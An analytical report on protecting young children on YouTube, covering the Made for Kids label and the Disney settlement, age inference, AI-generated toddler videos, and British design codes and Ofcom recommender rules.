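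In July, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy (2019) had already written to the FTC to oppose any settlement that left children's videos on the main site and made creators responsible for opting out of targeted ads. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Slaughter (2019), compared it in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* to a fence with three sides, because it didn't require YouTube to check whether uploaders were telling the truth. She wanted YouTube to run a classifier as a backstop, since it already sorted videos by age group. Simons and Wilson (2019) replied in *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* that YouTube could satisfy such a requirement with a half-hearted tool, which would probably also catch channels that weren't for children. YouTube ended up using a classifier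 anyway, which has caught mislabeled videos but has also made mistakes.

### What the label controls

YouTube introduced the Made for Kids label in November 2019, and the label's restrictions took effect in January 2020. The table combines the list in YouTube's *Set your channel or video's audience* with the description in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which opened the case against Disney.

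| | "Made for kids" | "Not made for kids" |
|---|---|---|
| Data about the viewer | Limited collection | Ordinary collection |
| Ads | Not personalized | Can be personalized |
| Comments and live chat | Off | Available |
| Next video on autoplay | Only videos "made for kids" | Can be videos "not made for kids" |
| Notifications, saving to a playlist | Off | Available |

The restrictions apply to everyone who watches a labeled video, including adults, according to Ars Technica's *YouTube decides it’s easier to treat all watchers of kids’ content*. Most of the missing features rely on data about the viewer, so the restrictions make more sense as a privacy measure than as a list of what is bad for children. For example, a parent on the main site can't save labeled songs to a playlist, even though a playlist that ended helped the preschoolers in Hiniker's study stop watching on their own.

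### Who sets the label

An uploader can label each video separately or choose a default for a whole channel. The default covers existing and future videos, but a label on an individual video overrides it. Once the default is set, the uploader can add videos without considering whether each one is made for kids. For bulk uploads, YouTube's *Uploading a video as Made for Kids using CSV templates* says the label is optional if the channel has a default. A screenshot in the Disney complaint shows that the default for general channels read "I never upload content that's made for kids." The same option on YouTube's main help page says "almost never", which at least suggests that some videos may need a different label.

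YouTube's classifier looks for videos that are clearly aimed at young children. If the uploader hasn't chosen a label, YouTube may add one, which the uploader can usually change. If the uploader has chosen "not made for kids" and YouTube detects "error or abuse", YouTube can replace the label and lock it. The uploader can then appeal once per video.

YouTube also warns uploaders not to rely on the classifier, because it may miss videos that the FTC would count as children's. YouTube won't tell uploaders whether they have labeled a video correctly. In *Frequently asked questions about “made for kids”*, YouTube says it leaves the choice to uploaders because they know their content best. They do, but the law also considers who is watching, and YouTube concedes on the same page that the statistics it gives uploaders aren't designed to show this.

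### How Disney's videos got the wrong label

From 2020 Disney uploaded videos to more than 1,250 YouTube channels. According to the complaint, filed on September 2, 2025, Disney's policy was to choose an audience label for each channel and apply it to every upload. Any children's video on a "not made for kids" channel was therefore mislabeled.

The Pixar channel, for instance, was labeled "not made for kids" and included clips from the *Cars* films. The Pixar Cars channel, which had only *Cars* videos, was labeled "made for kids". Two very similar clips could therefore have opposite labels, and a child who searched for the film could open either one without seeing the channel's page.

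In June 2020 YouTube told Disney that it had changed the labels on more than 300 videos to "made for kids", including videos from *Toy Story*, *Frozen* and *Coco*. Disney's privacy staff knew about the changes, but the company kept its policy. Mislabeled children's videos still had open comments and targeted ads, and Disney earned money from the ads. YouTube could also autoplay other "not made for kids" videos after them.

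Channel defaults don't explain all the errors. Between 2020 and 2022, YouTube also corrected videos that Disney had labeled "not made for kids" on channels whose default was "made for kids", so someone must have changed a correct default to a wrong label. On at least one channel, Disney had chosen to review every video individually and still mislabeled some.

Slaughter had expected famous companies such as Mattel and Hasbro to label their videos honestly because they had a lot to lose. She was more worried about small and foreign channels that the FTC would struggle to reach. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, FTC Chairman Ferguson (2025) accused Disney of circumventing YouTube's safeguards. The policy described in the complaint looks more like a large company's shortcut than an attempt to deceive, but Disney profited from it and had known about hundreds of errors for five years.

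Disney settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $10 million, and a federal judge approved the order in late December 2025, according to the FTC and PPC Land's *Made for kids*. PPC Land puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. At that rate, $10 million would cover 188 violations, fewer than the number of videos YouTube corrected in June 2020.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation of Parties for Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) requires Disney to start a program, within 180 days of the order, that reviews whether each of its YouTube videos is for children. Disney must run the program for ten years, put an employee in charge, train staff every year and assess in writing how well the program works. Disney makes the judgments itself, though the FTC can demand its records.

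Ferguson acknowledged that the reviews would be a burden. But if Disney had 50,000 videos averaging four minutes each, one person could watch them all in about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of full-time work.

### Why one wrong default is worse than scattered mistakes

Suppose a channel has 1,000 videos, of which 100 are for children. Its owner sets the default to "not made for kids" and never changes it. On a second channel with the same mix, an employee labels each video separately and gets a random 10% wrong.

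| | One wrong default | Separate labels, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Children's videos labeled "not made for kids" | 100 | 10 |
| Other videos labeled "made for kids" | 0 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that five random children's videos are all mislabeled | 100% | about 0.001% |

The labels on both channels are 90% accurate, but the default mislabels every children's video. A child who watches five of them has no protection during any of the five, whereas on the careless employee's channel most of the five would be labeled correctly. The careless employee reduces the channel's income more, because 90 general videos lose their comments and personalized ads, so an owner who cared only about money would prefer the default.

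Errors from a default are easier to find and fix, because they all have the same cause. Anyone who checked a few children's videos on the channel would see the pattern. But correcting the videos one at a time leaves the default in place. If YouTube fixed all 100 and the owner kept uploading 20 videos a month with the same mix, there would be 120 new errors after five years.

Errors of this kind can also spread to other systems. A classifier trained on many labels can often ignore scattered mistakes because they don't form a pattern, but one trained on the Pixar channel's labels could learn that clips of talking cars aren't for children.

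### Mistakes in the other direction

In 2022 YouTube's classifier labeled "Show For Children", a three-minute horror video from Kris Straub's horror channel, Local58TV, as made for kids. The title may have caused the error, though YouTube's reasons aren't public. Al-Sibai reports in *YouTube Marked Horror Video as “For Kids,” Wouldn’t Let Creator Reverse It* that Straub couldn't change the label back himself. Malwarebytes' *YouTube AI wrongfully flags horror short “Show for Children”* (2022) explains that he had to appeal.

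The creator loses comments and income from this kind of error, but it can hurt children too. YouTube is more likely to recommend labeled videos alongside other children's videos. Under the autoplay rule described in the Disney complaint, a horror video with the wrong label could also play straight after a cartoon.

Even a correct label has drawbacks. *COPPAcalypse?*, a study in *Management Science*, followed 5,066 top American channels through the change in January 2020. Relative to other channels over the same period, children's channels produced 18% less content and lost 20% of their views. Their share of original content fell by 9%, manual captioning by 28%, and viewers' ratings by 9%. Their creators also moved toward videos that didn't need the label.

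The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but the pandemic began within weeks and could have affected them differently. Still, children stuck at home probably watched more, so the pandemic is a poor explanation for the drop in views. If the study is right, a rule that protected children's privacy also made their videos somewhat worse.

### A label for the audience, not for quality

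According to YouTube's FAQ, the "made for kids" label means only that children are a video's main audience or that the video is directed at them. The label is easy to mistake for a recommendation, but YouTube uses other rules to decide whether a video is appropriate, and the label doesn't get a video into YouTube Kids.

The fake cartoon in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig would qualify for the label if its maker was aiming at small children. So would every video that the toddler study classed as "disturbing". An AI-generated counting song that doesn't teach counting also qualifies. A gentle animated film that appeals to everyone may not qualify, because YouTube tells creators that being suitable for all ages isn't enough.

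Perfect labeling would therefore not remove bad children's videos, and the autoplay rule would keep showing a child both good and bad ones. But the label still matters for quality because YouTube applies its quality principles to videos "made for kids", and it might not apply them to a bad children's video with the wrong label.

### Estimating the viewer's age instead

Disney can stop its reviews if YouTube abolishes the label or determines the age, age range or age category of all its users. In the second case, YouTube must also restrict the collection of children's data in line with COPPA, or enable Disney to do so. The FTC hopes this exception will encourage age assurance, which means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Some design codes for children also call for age assurance.

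There is a good case for it, because a video's label is only a guess about who is watching. If YouTube knew each viewer's age, it could turn off targeted ads for a child watching a *Cars* clip and leave them on for an adult fan. Labeling mistakes would then do less damage to privacy and income.

YouTube began estimating American users' ages on August 13, 2025, after doing so in other countries, according to Android Authority's *PSA* (2025). A machine-learning model estimates whether a user is over or under 18, regardless of the birth date on the account. YouTube says the model uses, among other things, the kinds of videos the user searches for and watches and the age of the account. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, YouTube turns off personalized ads, blocks age-restricted videos, limits repeated recommendations on some subjects and turns on bedtime reminders. An adult misjudged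 as a minor can correct the mistake with a government ID, a credit card or a selfie.

The model has mistaken adults for minors. Android Central's *YouTube's age verification system is back to calling adults kids* describes many complaints about this on Reddit after a later stage of the rollout. Complaints don't show the error rate, and they almost entirely leave out the opposite error, because a 12-year-old the model mistakes for an adult has little reason to complain. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) notes that AI can often estimate an age accurately but can't verify a birth date.

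A toddler on a parent's account is a harder case still, because the two share one history. If the model classifies the user as an adult, the toddler can get personalized ads on any video without the Made for Kids label. If it classifies the user as a minor, the parent loses some features and can show an ID to get them back, but YouTube then treats the toddler as an adult again. Slaughter warned of a related problem in 2019, that autoplay on a parent's device might choose videos to suit the parent's tastes.

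By mid-2026 YouTube was using the model in the United States, Britain, Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In September Google extended it to Canada (McConvey, 2026, *Google rolls out age inference in Canada*) and Türkiye (Karal, 2026, *YouTube, Türkiye'de yaş tahmini dönemini başlattı*). McConvey questioned Google's term "age estimation", because under an international standard age inference should rely on verified information.

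In this form, the model doesn't seem to meet the conditions of Disney's exception. It separates users at 18, while COPPA's limit is 13. YouTube does require parental consent for accounts of users it knows to be under 13, according to a court declaration published by the trade association CCIA (2024), but that doesn't help with children it hasn't identified. The model also has no account history for someone who watches signed out. Turning off personalized ads doesn't by itself stop data collection, and the model needs a child's viewing history to identify the viewer as a child. PPC Land reports that the FTC made age checks legally safer in February 2026 by giving age-verification technology conditional protection from enforcement.

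Even a perfect age check would replace only part of what the label does. The exception in Disney's order concerns personal information, but the FTC also counted autoplay and open comments among the harms of Disney's mistakes. If Disney stopped reviewing its videos, YouTube might know that a three-year-old was watching but have less reliable information about which videos were meant for children that age.

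## AI-generated videos for toddlers

A video can have the correct audience label and still be worthless to a child. In 2025 and 2026, people used cheap AI tools to make many such videos. Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* is a New York Times investigation published in February 2026. In one video it describes, a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with four legs and two arms hatches from an egg. In another, animals form out of paint squirted into a glass of water and then grow mermaid tails. Many of the channels involved describe themselves as educational and name toddlers or preschoolers as their audience.

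Critics call this material "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated content made in bulk to get views. Much of it appears in Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, where a swipe brings up the next one. None of the AI-generated videos in the Times investigation ran much longer than 30 seconds.

### Why people make them

Some YouTubers teach others how to make money from these videos. Jenny Radesky, the University of Michigan pediatrician who led the study of children's searches, described their advice at Brookings' July 2026 panel *Behind the Screen*. The YouTubers recommend making "faceless" videos, in which the maker never appears, with small animals, letters and nursery rhymes, and uploading so many that one eventually trends. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay told the same panel that some AI channels publish thousands of videos a month, while an animation studio might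 publish a few.

Producing cheap videos in bulk can be profitable even if almost all of them fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one Short in 500 gets a million views and earns $2,000, and the others earn nothing. The average video then earns $4. If a generated video costs $1, its maker gains $3 on average, so making 1,000 a month yields an average monthly profit of $3,000. An animator who spends $300 on each video loses $296 on average, and would need 15% of them to be hits to break even. The maker of the $1 videos has little reason to work out which ones are any good before uploading them, since it is cheaper to upload them all and see which succeed.

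Franz noted that videos with the Made for Kids label earn less because their ads aren't personalized. If they earned a quarter as much, the $1 videos in the example would only break even.

Even small profits can be attractive where wages are low. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* cites the journalist Max Read, who says that most makers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where a successful channel can earn more than the median wage. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, told Lajka that making AI videos for children had become her full-time job. MPR News (2025) reported that a student named Garilao earned more from AI videos than he could expect in a year at an entry-level job.

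### One session after a nursery rhyme

Over several weeks, the Times opened a private browser at different times of day and played videos from popular children's channels, including CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel. The reporters then spent 15 minutes at a time scrolling through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, and reviewed more than 1,000 videos. To identify AI-generated videos, they looked for YouTube's AI label and for errors such as extra limbs or garbled text. They also used an AI detector but didn't give its error rate.

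The best-known result comes from a single session. After CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos watched in 15 minutes appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Lajka doesn't give the share for the other sessions or for all 1,000 videos, or say how many videos this session included. If 17 out of 40 were AI-generated, the 95% confidence interval would be about 29% to 58%. Even that range assumes the videos were independent draws, but YouTube chose them all to follow the same starting point. The reporters may also have singled out this session because it was striking.

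The figure shows that a toddler who watches an ordinary nursery rhyme can get a feed in which 40% of the videos are AI-generated. It doesn't measure how often this happens or estimate the share of AI-generated videos on YouTube as a whole. Fairplay nevertheless wrote that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content, and Franz said much the same at Brookings.

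### Kapwing's counts

Another widely quoted figure, 21%, comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Kapwing benefits from publicity among people who make videos, and many of its potential customers compete with AI channels for viewers. For the report, which uses data from October 2025, Kapwing created a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts. It counted 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 as "brainrot", a broader, overlapping category of compulsive nonsense.

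Kapwing used only one account, which wasn't a child's, and didn't start from a children's video. Its definition of AI slop requires the content to be careless and low in quality, but it reports the 104 videos only as AI-generated, so it isn't clear whether anyone judged their quality. Kapwing acknowledged that only Google could say whether the result came from the recommender or from the number of such uploads.

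The company also examined the 100 most popular channels in every country, 15,000 in total. The Guardian's *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* reports that 278 of them contained only AI slop. Southern's (2026) *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* describes a later test in which the rate of AI slop on a new TikTok account was about three times YouTube's.

| Count | What it covers | Result |
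|---|---|---|
| The Times, published February 2026 | One 15-minute session of Shorts after a CoComelon video | Over 40% with AI visuals |
| Kapwing, October 2025 | First 500 Shorts on one new account | 21% AI-generated |
| Kapwing, October 2025 | 15,000 popular channels | 1.9% showed only AI slop |
| Kapwing, June 2026 | Recommended videos on one new TikTok account | 59% AI slop |

None of these counts measures what a typical toddler sees. A better study would collect the viewing histories of many children, as Woods and colleagues did, and check whether each video was AI-generated.

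### Why cartoons need no AI label

Since 2024 YouTube has required uploaders to disclose AI-generated content that looks realistic. Its announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, exempted "clearly unrealistic content, such as animation". The purpose was to stop viewers from mistaking a fake event, such as a tornado heading for a city, for a real one. The exemption makes sense for that purpose, because no adult will think the horse with arms is real. But a parent wants to know whether anybody thought about what a child would get from the video.

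YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* makes a partial exception by including generated music in its examples of what uploaders must disclose. A cartoon nursery rhyme might therefore need a disclosure for its soundtrack but not for its pictures. However, Lajka found that uploaders didn't consistently disclose even realistic AI visuals.

In May 2026 YouTube began automatically detecting photorealistic AI content and labeling it when the uploader hadn't said whether AI was used. It also moved the label onto the video in Shorts. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) explains that any disclosure for an animated video stays in the expanded description, which a viewer has to open. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026) pointed out that this gives musicians a reason to prefer animated visuals. Makers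 of children's videos have the same reason, and most probably preferred cartoons already.

Even a perfect label would have a limited effect, because YouTube says a label alone doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, and a two-year-old can't read one. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, used to put on her own YouTube account for her two-year-old while she made dinner. The girl learned to scroll through Shorts by herself, and Sims later found disturbing ones in the watch history.

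### YouTube's response and the Fairplay letter

The Times sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube suspended all five from its Partner Program, through which channels earn ad revenue, and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the app. YouTube took down another video entirely because it broke the site's child safety rules. That video showed animals changing color after someone injected them with a syringe. Similar videos stayed up on the same channel.

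On April 1, 2026, Fairplay, formerly the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, sent the heads of Google and YouTube a letter signed by 135 organizations and 102 experts. Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), the press release for the letter, lists six demands. Fairplay wanted YouTube to label all AI-generated content, keep it out of YouTube Kids, ban it from "made for kids" videos on the main site, and stop recommending it to anyone under 18. It also asked for a switch for parents to turn off AI content and an end to investment in AI videos for children. Google's AI fund had just invested $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes such videos.

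One of these demands shows how easily a default can be misstated. Fairplay's press release asked for the parental switch to be "off by default", while Franz said at Brookings that it should be on by default. She presumably meant the same thing, that children shouldn't see AI videos unless a parent allows them, but an engineer who followed the wrong version would build the opposite.

The press release also gives a doubtful revenue figure of more than $4.25 million a year for the top AI slop channels aimed at children. This matches Kapwing's estimate for a single channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which features a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing doesn't describe it as a children's channel, and took the number from a site that estimates income from views.

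YouTube spokesman Boot Bullwinkle replied that the company limited AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels", according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. YouTube was also developing AI labels for the app. The limit amounts to an allowlist for AI video, which is sensible but works only on videos that YouTube recognizes as AI-generated. Lajka had found AI-generated videos easy to find in the app two months before.

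In *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026), Franz said that YouTube was taking "a Band-Aid approach" by acting on the channels that journalists happened to find. The main site also still had no filter for parents. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reported in November that users could only reduce their exposure, for example by watching fewer Shorts. YouTube (2026) had promised in January that parents would be able to set their children's time on Shorts to zero, but that setting also blocks the good Shorts.

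### Enforcement during 2026

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had named "managing AI slop" as a priority in January. That month Kapwing checked its list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels and found that 16, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, were gone or empty. Eleven had disappeared and five still existed without any videos, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*, though many reports said that YouTube had terminated all 16. Bandar Apna Dost, the top earner in Kapwing's estimates, still had more than 400 videos up, according to Palazon's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*.

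Google researchers have also described a system that works on a much larger scale by judging groups of channels together. According to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, one part looks for scripts built on the same template and for channels that publish faster than a person could. Another part groups accounts that seem to share an origin. When enough accounts in a group reuse a pattern, the system terminates the whole group. Over six months it terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups. Google has not confirmed exactly how YouTube uses it.

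The system can find a pattern that no single video reveals, which YouTube's checks on home videos could not do in 2019. But a legitimate studio may also use templates and publish on a schedule. The researchers report that less than 1% of the terminations were overturned, but that is only a lower limit on the error rate because it leaves out wrongly terminated owners who never appealed or who appealed and lost. If one wrongly terminated owner in ten appealed and won, a 1% overturn rate would mean that 10% of the terminations were wrong.

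By June YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video felt like AI slop. Toddlers can't answer this survey or the earlier ones, and adults may rate how artificial a video looks instead of how good it is. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that people who made faceless videos entirely by themselves complained that YouTube's recommender now favored hosts who appeared on camera. If so, hand-drawn cartoons would be at a disadvantage along with generated ones.

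In July YouTube rewrote its ad revenue rules to name three kinds of video that can't earn money: "generic or repetitive" content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas that pose as experts on sensitive subjects. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) noted that the wording was clearer but the policy hadn't changed. In August Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* quoted Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, as saying the company was "agnostic" about the tools people used. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) also stressed that the rules don't ban AI videos.

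Taking away ad revenue deters makers only if it happens often enough. In the example above, YouTube would have to withhold payment for three out of every four hits before the $1 videos stopped making a profit.

On December 5, Kotzer (2026) reported in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* that YouTube planned to end ad revenue for AI-generated music and introduce tools to flag it. If YouTube applies such a rule to children's videos, it could affect toddler videos more than the AI label does, because so many of them are songs.

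### What is known about harm

Radesky told the Brookings panel that high-quality educational programs correlate with better language skills, and low-quality ones with more behavior and sleep problems. These correlations don't establish that the videos are the cause. Radesky has also found that children from poorer families and those without good childcare watch more YouTube, and those circumstances could also affect language and sleep.

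Few studies have directly tested how short videos affect young children. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told Lajka that these videos move too fast for children under five and are usually too short for a plot or useful context. Her view fits what researchers know about how young children follow stories.

Some of the more alarming claims are conjecture. McCall Booth, also at Georgetown, suggested that children who get used to lifelike but impossible scenes may later find it harder to spot fakes. Dana Suskind of the University of Chicago called the videos "toddler misinformation" that arrives while the brain is being wired for life. Early childhood matters for brain development, but we can't infer from that how these videos affect it.

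Neither Lajka's article nor the Brookings panel cites a study comparing AI-generated videos with equally cheap ones made by people, so AI may do no harm beyond adding to the supply of bad videos. That could still be harmful, because Radesky worries that poor videos crowd better ones out of the feed, which depends only on how many there are and how much time a child has.

The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated and highly sensationalized videos for young children. Fairplay wants YouTube to act because there is no evidence that AI slop is safe. Parents lose almost nothing by being this cautious, since there are plenty of good programs to watch instead. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to ban all AI animation for children, because a ban would also exclude any good videos that people make with these tools.

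### The difficulty of writing down quality

A reviewer who watched the fake Peppa Pig dentist video in 2017 could identify what was wrong with it. The makers of the AI-generated videos often have nothing to disguise. Many of these videos contain no violence or sexual content, so a reviewer who checks them against the content rules has to approve them.

YouTube's quality principles covered nonsensical videos, which YouTube says often result from "mass production or autogeneration". But the company says its reviewers can't watch every video on a channel that earns money, so they may concentrate on the newest and most popular ones. On a channel with thousands of uploads a month, this would leave nearly all the videos unreviewed.

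In a guide for makers of children's Shorts, YouTube tries to define more precisely what makes a video incomprehensible. Some causes are technical, such as poor sound or too many rapid cuts, and software can measure those. Others are creative, as when a video "feels random/pointless". But people disagree about what is pointless. Peekaboo, for example, can seem pointless to anyone over three but not to a toddler.

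Rules about repetition are even harder to apply to videos for toddlers. YouTube's July examples of generic content include videos that put characters in the same situation over and over with the same outcome. That describes a lot of slop, but deliberate repetition also helps small children remember. *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a PBS Kids series that child development experts help to write, repeats a song within each episode to reinforce its lesson. A classifier would have to distinguish deliberate repetition from lazy repetition, and the two may look much the same on screen.

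Some rules are easy to write because they name things a labeler can check for. In March 2026, for example, YouTube barred ads on shocking videos that show young-looking characters, human or not, in distress, with things like gore or body parts. No similar list of visible things would separate a good counting song from a bad one.

Whether a video is AI-generated is an inadequate test of its quality, though an appealing one because it is a question of fact. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings panel that the real difference is whether the makers designed a video around children's development. Franz estimated to Gioino that only about 5% of YouTube videos for children under eight are high in quality. If she is even roughly right, a ban on AI-generated videos would leave many bad ones in place.

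PBS Kids judges quality partly by watching how children respond to its shows. Its producers choose learning goals before anyone writes a script, show unfinished episodes to children, and change whatever confuses or bores them. This work can take months for an 11-minute story, so YouTube could never do it for every upload. But it could ask channels for evidence of such testing before recommending them to the youngest viewers. This would favor established studios, so YouTube would need another way for small animators to qualify, such as having specialists watch a sample of their videos.

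## Design codes for children in Britain and California

Lawmakers who want companies to treat children well online also have to specify what that means. A design code sets legal standards for how companies must build online services that children are likely to use. Britain's first code, which took full effect in September 2021 after a one-year transition period, consists mainly of broad principles. California borrowed much of it for an act passed in 2022, which courts have blocked in whole or in part since 2023. In July 2025, Britain added a second, more precise set of rules that directly covers recommender systems.

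### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

The best-known British case about recommended content is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, who ended her life in November 2017 after viewing content about suicide and self-harm. An inquest in September 2022 examined what she had seen. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, according to *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from her family's lawyers, Leigh Day.

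According to The Independent, Walker found that the sites' algorithms had sometimes led to "binge periods", in which Molly saw a great deal of material at once, including some she hadn't asked for. He thought these periods probably had a negative effect on her. His finding distinguishes material a child looks for from material a recommender adds, and a company is more clearly responsible for what its recommender adds.

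Judson Hoffman of Pinterest told the inquest that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. But Elizabeth Lagone of Meta, which owns Instagram, said she believed that posts the family described as encouraging suicide were safe, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*. Lagone and the family disagreed about which posts were harmful, so a rule against recommending harmful posts would not have settled their disagreement.

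An inquest examines a single death, so it can't show how often recommendations harm teenagers. Walker concluded only that the content had contributed to Molly's death in a "more than minimal way", but he thought the risk serious enough to call for action. On October 13, he addressed a report on preventing future deaths, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. Its six recommendations included separate platforms for adults and children and a review of the sites' algorithms, according to BBC News' *Molly Russell*. He also wanted the government to consider an independent regulator, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). Britain's first design code was already in force, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later.

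### Britain's open standards

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, wrote the first code, *Age appropriate design*. Its 15 standards cover the child's best interests, impact assessments, age-appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, a company's own policies, default settings, data minimization, data sharing, location tracking, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys, and tools for exercising privacy rights.

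Companies must make the child's best interests a primary consideration when they design a service, a principle that the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) attributes to the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. The ICO's *Code standards* also bars companies from using children's data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or in ways that go against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. It requires high-privacy settings by default unless a company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests.

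Profiling means using someone's data to predict things such as what they will like, so it includes most personalized recommendation. Under the code it must be off by default, with a similar exception for compelling reasons. A company that profiles children must protect them from harmful effects, such as a feed that damages their health. The ICO holds a company responsible for what it recommends based on a child's history, even if other users made the content. It considers the company more responsible in this case than when a child looks for the same content, which is close to the distinction Walker drew at the inquest.

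The government described the standards as design principles, not technical standards. Their legal force comes from data protection law, which requires companies to use personal data fairly. The code explains what fairness to children involves. Ignoring a standard isn't an offense in itself, but the ICO must take the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken the law, and it can fine those that have.

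A company that wants to recommend videos to children assesses the risks in writing and chooses its own safeguards. The ICO can later decide that those safeguards were inadequate. In 2026 the ICO updated its general guidance on children's data with case studies and references to the code, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles.

The approach is limited by its basis in data protection. Suppose one site plays the same frightening cartoon after every nursery rhyme, using no data about the viewer, and another picks that cartoon based on a child's viewing history. The child sees the same thing on both, but the first site faces much less legal risk under this code.

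### Ofcom's rules for recommenders

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which deals with content directly. Its children's codes include three measures for recommenders. The table is based on Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* and its shorter summary, *Protecting children from harms online* (2025).

| Subject | Which services | What the company should do |
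|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, pornography | Those at medium or high risk of such content | Keep anything that may be such content out of children's feeds |
| Violence, hate, dangerous challenges and some other harmful content | Those at medium or high risk of such content | Keep it out of children's feeds or make it much less prominent |
| Negative feedback | Those with over 7 million monthly British users and at medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content | Let children reject a recommended item, then remove it from their feed and show fewer like it |

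The word "may" in the first row matters because it means companies have to do more than act on content already flagged as harmful. Ofcom tightened the recommender measures to require this between the draft and the final version, according to Figueiredo (2025), in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*. In the terms used earlier, Ofcom chose high recall at the expense of precision.

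Suppose a site has a million posts, of which 1,000 encourage self-harm. A filter that flags only clear cases catches 600 of them and wrongly flags 400 harmless posts. If engineers set it to flag anything doubtful, it catches 950 and wrongly flags 20,000. Deleting everything flagged by the second setting would be a poor choice, since some of those 20,000 posts might come from people describing their recovery. Leaving the flagged posts out of a feed is more reasonable, because the code doesn't require the company to delete them, and the company can recommend a post again if a moderator finds it harmless.

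The measures also sensibly default to protecting every British user except those the company has identified as adults with a highly effective age check. A company that doesn't know who is watching therefore has to treat the viewer as a child. This helps a child who uses a site without an account, but a toddler on a parent's account can lose the protection as soon as the parent passes the check. The feedback measure, like YouTube's surveys, doesn't help toddlers.

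The Online Safety Act treats companies that adopt Ofcom's measures as having complied with the duties that the measures cover, a protection that companies can't get by following the ICO's principles. A company may use methods other than Ofcom's, but it must record what it did and why it believes this was enough.

But exact rules leave gaps. Some of the act's main duties on harmful content apply only where the risk comes from the nature of the content "rather than the fact of its dissemination". When YouTube recommended innocent home videos to the wrong adults, the risk came from dissemination. Ofcom's three recommender measures wouldn't have covered that case either, because they protect only children's feeds.

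The categories also leave out worthless content. An AI-generated counting song that teaches nothing isn't violent, hateful or about self-harm. A company has to act on other harmful content only if its own risk assessment identifies that kind of content, so it would have to act on these songs only if it decided that songs it profits from are harmful.

### Fines so far

The largest fines came from the ICO, which fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for illegally using the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13. TikTok lost its appeal in August 2026 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). The following month it dropped a further appeal and agreed to pay, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026), which puts the number of children at about 1.75 million. The ICO's estimate is for a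 period before companies had to follow the design code, so the fine shows what the ICO could do under ordinary data protection law.

Reddit's case is more relevant to the code. The ICO fined the company £14.47 million in February 2026, and the fine became final in December when Reddit withdrew its appeal (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). The ICO found that Reddit had no robust age checks, although its terms barred children under 13, and so had no lawful basis for using those children's data. Reddit also had no written assessment of the risks to children before January 2025. The company said it still disagreed with the decision (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

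In both cases the ICO relied on fairly definite failures, such as not writing a risk assessment. Neither fine required the ICO to decide whether a particular recommendation was in a child's best interests, so we still know little about how it would apply the vaguest parts of its code to a video feed.

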